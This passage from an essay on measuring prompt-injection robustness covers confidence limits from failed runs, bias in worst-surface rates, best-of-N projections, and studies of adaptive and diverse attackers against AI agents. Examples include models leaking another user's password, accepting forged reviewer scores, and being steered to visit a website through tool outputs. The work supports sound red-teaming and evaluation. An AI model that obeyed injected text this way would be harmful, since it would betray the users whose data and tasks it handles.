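One fix is to search for a working payload before the sweep. A tester could spend 200 tries per case on a single surface (24,000 runs), sweep with the best payloads, and then search the two weakest surfaces. That comes to 76,680 runs, or 8% of the full search. The risk is that the first surface is a strong one. Spreading the first 200 tries over all 13 surfaces avoids that risk and takes about as many runs, but it allows only 15 tries per surface in each case.

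### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a fixed attack has a true success rate p, and a tester runs it n times independently. The chance that every run fails is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that n independent attempts all fail drops below 5% when n reaches 299. A tester who sees 299 failures and no successes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n failures and no successes rule out success rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

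| Runs, all failures | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 403 | 0.7% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The third row corresponds to the browser test of Claude Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a user might face, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

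These limits apply to the attack the tester ran, not to the best attack available. Sakib and colleagues' template failed 403 times against GPT-5.4 through tool outputs, which puts its success rate there below 0.8%. That result doesn't limit the template's success rate through tool descriptions, where it often worked, or the rate that better wording could achieve.

The calculation also assumes independent runs. Repeating one case 299 times gives evidence about that case alone, and a model at its least random setting may give the same answer every time. Guo and colleagues' testbed has 120 cases, so 299 runs on one surface would include each case two or three times. If repeats of a case always agree, the effective sample is at most 120 and the limit rises to 2.5%. The effective sample may be smaller still, because the cases share tasks and goals.

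A claim about the conditional ASR can use only the runs in which the agent read the payload. If the payload is in a README that the agent opens in 5% of its runs, a tester needs about 6,000 runs to get 299 readings.

To claim with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 1% on all 13 surfaces, a tester needs 299 runs on each surface, or 3,887 in total, without a successful attack. The tester doesn't need a stricter standard for each surface, although making many comparisons usually requires one. If the claim is false, at least one surface has a rate of 1% or more. That surface has at most a 5% chance of getting through its 299 runs without a successful attack, so the chance that all 13 do can't exceed 5%.

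A tester who singles out the surfaces that passed needs to correct for that selection. If all 13 surfaces had a true attack success rate of exactly 1%, there would be a 48% chance that at least one of them would show no successful attacks in 299 runs. A developer who published only that surface's result would make a vulnerable agent look safe.

Good agents usually fail the strict rule. An agent with a true attack success rate of 0.1% on every surface, a tenth of the claimed limit, has only a 2% chance of getting through all 3,887 runs without a successful attack. A more useful design allows up to three successes in 773 runs per surface. It requires 10,049 runs instead of 3,887, but it supports the same claim at the same confidence, and this agent would pass about 90% of the time.

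### The highest of several noisy rates

When some attacks do succeed, a tester who reports the worst surface faces the opposite problem. Suppose two surfaces both have a true rate of 20%, and the tester runs 25 attacks on each. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 25) = 8 percentage points.

One of the two surfaces will usually score above 20% by luck, and the tester reports that score. The higher score averages about 24.5%. With 13 equally weak surfaces, it averages about 33%, so reporting the worst-surface ASR would make one surface look weaker than the others when it isn't.

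More runs reduce the average overstatement, to about 3.5 points with 360 runs on each of 13 surfaces. A tester can remove it by using one set of runs to choose the worst surface and a fresh set to measure it.

Despite this upward bias, a worst-surface ASR is not a safe upper limit, because a weak payload often lowers the figure by much more than measurement noise raises it. In Guo and colleagues' testbed, GPT-5.4's ASR was 0% under template attacks but 33% under a trained attacker.

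### From one try to a hundred

An attack with a 1% chance on each of 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

That figure assumes that every case is equally hard. If one case in fifty gives way half the time and the others never do, the average per try is still 1%, but the ASR after 100 tries is only 2%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by assigning each harmful request its own success probability and using a beta distribution to describe how these probabilities vary. A tester makes a few attempts per request, estimates the distribution's two parameters, α and β, and projects the ASR for a larger number of tries, N. Under this model,

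ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average per try is again 1%, and the ASR after 100 tries is 22%.

The published attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol are 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% within 15. A beta distribution fitted to both figures projects about 38% within 100 attempts, while a constant 3.1% chance per attempt would give 96%. The projection is only an illustration, because two figures are too few to test a curve with two parameters.

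The method works only if some attempts succeed. If every attempt fails, the tester can't tell whether the agent is hard to attack everywhere or has a few weak cases that the test missed. The method also assumes that attempts on one request are independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than it predicts.

### What fifteen rounds of feedback add

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from more tries and from learning. They wrote 21 scenarios, such as a conference assistant that must reject a weak paper and a coding assistant whose context contains another user's password. In each scenario, an attacking model writes the text for a single input. If the attack fails, the attacker sees the defending model's reply and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus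 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests in total.

| Rounds allowed | ASR against Opus 4.6 | ASR against GPT-5.4 | ASR against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A tester who stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. GPT-5.4 looks slightly more robust than Opus after ten rounds and slightly less robust after fifteen, but neither difference is large enough to be reliable. The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so 15 tries on each surface, as in the first stage above, could easily miss a weakness.

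Learning from earlier attempts mattered as much as the number of tries. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same 15 tries but no history succeeded in none. A developer could truthfully report hundreds of failed attempts by attackers without that history, but this would reveal little about how the system fares against attackers who have it.

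The result also depends on the attacker. Attacks written by GPT-5.4 succeeded against Opus in 2.9% of contests, while attacks written by Opus itself succeeded in 14.3%. In a related competition where everyone used the same model, the attack success rate varied by 23 percentage points depending on the software competitors built around the attacker.

Jain and colleagues report that pooling all three attackers uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful texts as the best attacker alone. But pooling also used three times as many contests, which makes the result weaker evidence for using a variety of attackers. No two successful contests produced the same text, so the count of distinct texts is the same as the count of successes. Three rounds with the best attacker might have found as many.

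The evidence for varying the scenarios is better. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, Opus leaked the other user's password in 38, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini. Gemini accepted forged reviewer scores in 47 contests, while GPT-5.4 did so in one and Opus in none. A red team that dropped one of these scenarios to run more rounds of the other would have missed the main weakness of either Opus or Gemini.

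Reusing old attacks takes less work than searching for new ones, but it's a poor substitute. When Jain and colleagues replayed the texts from successful contests, the attack worked again in 67% of trials against the same model and 12% against a different one. A new model that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to those found by a new search.

Scoring methods can also produce false zeros. In a scenario about confidential vendor assessments, the main check found no leaks in 45 contests, but a broader check, which looked for protected text anywhere in the reply, flagged 24. Some of these replies only repeated text the attacker had supplied, so not all of them revealed a secret. The results also differ slightly between versions of the paper. Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 7.9% to 16.8%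 in the revised paper.

These contests took little compute by the standards of agent testing, because the defending models only wrote text and didn't run any tools. They still used an estimated 110 million tokens, or about 8,300 per round for attacker and defender together. Some of those tokens went to learning, since the attacker rereads its history before each new attempt.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack

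Many attempts are weaker evidence of robustness if they are all variations on one idea. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the variety of attacks by training defenses on successful ones. They reasoned that varied attacks should produce a more robust agent than repetitive ones.

Researchers compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice cases. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the cases and RL-Hammer in 33%. The researchers then retrained the model on each attacker's collection and tested it on 40 new cases with three unfamiliar attacks. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two training methods: reinforcement learning, in which the agent practices and receives rewards, and supervised training, in which it copies recorded good behavior. PIPETTE, the researchers' own attacker, earns an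 extra reward for using a new strategy. The table gives the highest attack success rate (ASR) among the three unfamiliar attacks.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
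| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Attacks collected on Llama-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |

PISmith's larger collection trained the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because only the first row shows a difference of more than one or two cases out of 40, with 19 successful attacks against 11. Each figure is also the highest of three noisy rates.

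PIPETTE's results are more consistent. It collected the most attacks and trained the strongest defense in every row, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. He et al. attribute its success to the variety of its attacks. To measure variety, they use a language model to describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, and software breaks these descriptions down into recurring strategies, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. A second model then rates how fully the known strategies explain a new attack. By this measure, the collections from RL-Hammer and PISmith stopped gaining new strategies early in training.

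Both attackers already had incentives to vary their output, but those incentives measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's paper reports that the attacker could satisfy a diversity reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that nobody has compared the strategy grader's ratings with human judgment. The three collections also differ in size and sampling, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

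The study covers successful attacks, but its lesson probably applies to failed ones too. Seven thousand failed rewordings of one trick are strong evidence that the trick doesn't work, but weak evidence about other tricks. Help Net Security advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques a vendor tested, how the agent held up over hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job. For an agent with many inputs, buyers would also need to know which techniques the vendor tried on each surface.

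### Checking that the attack could have worked

A search for attacks may find nothing because the agent is robust or because the search is bad. The simplest way to tell the difference is to run the same search on an agent known to be weak. If it fails there too, its failure on the defended agent is very little evidence of robustness. The adaptive attack on RAISED was similarly uninformative because it mostly received no reward to learn from.

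The AttriGuard tests included a good check that the attack search could break defenses. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON and 52% against PIGuard. Against AttriGuard, it succeeded in only 4 of 61 cases (6.6%), even though the attacking model had a description of the defense and could see which tool calls AttriGuard blocked.

The researchers also checked whether the attacker had simply run out of tries, by extending the limit from 200 to 500.

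| Defense | Cases broken within 200 tries | Cases broken within 500 tries |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 50 of 61 | 55 of 61 |
| PIGuard | 32 of 61 | 35 of 61 |
| PromptArmor | 18 of 61 | 19 of 61 |
| AttriGuard | 4 of 61 | 4 of 61 |

The extra tries used up to 42,000 runs and broke nine more cases in total, so the limit of 200 was not the main obstacle for this attacker. A red team with runs to spare would probably learn more by changing the search method, the attacker's goal or the surface.

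The choice of attack method can greatly change how vulnerable a model appears. In the PIPETTE study, two search programs each had about 250 tries per case against the same undefended model, GPT-OSS-20B. One succeeded in 50% of cases and the other in 92.5%. A developer who ran only the weaker program would have counted many vulnerable cases as safe.

Two teams can get very different results from similar methods. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign, while the version adapted for the AttriGuard tests succeeded in 25%. The AttriGuard team used a different sample of cases and allowed 200 tries, while Nasr's team allowed up to 800. Whatever caused the gap, the adapted search may have been weaker against this kind of defense, and the 6.6% success rate against AttriGuard might also rise with the original search.

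The four attacks that beat AttriGuard all had the same goal, to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker needed only to mention that the site had more information, and the agent treated the visit as part of the user's task. If the 61 sampled cases had excluded that goal, the search would have found no successful attacks, and a reader could have mistaken the result for complete protection. Even with the goal included, 4 successes in 61 cases are consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 16%. The test also covered only attacks that arrived through tool outputs.
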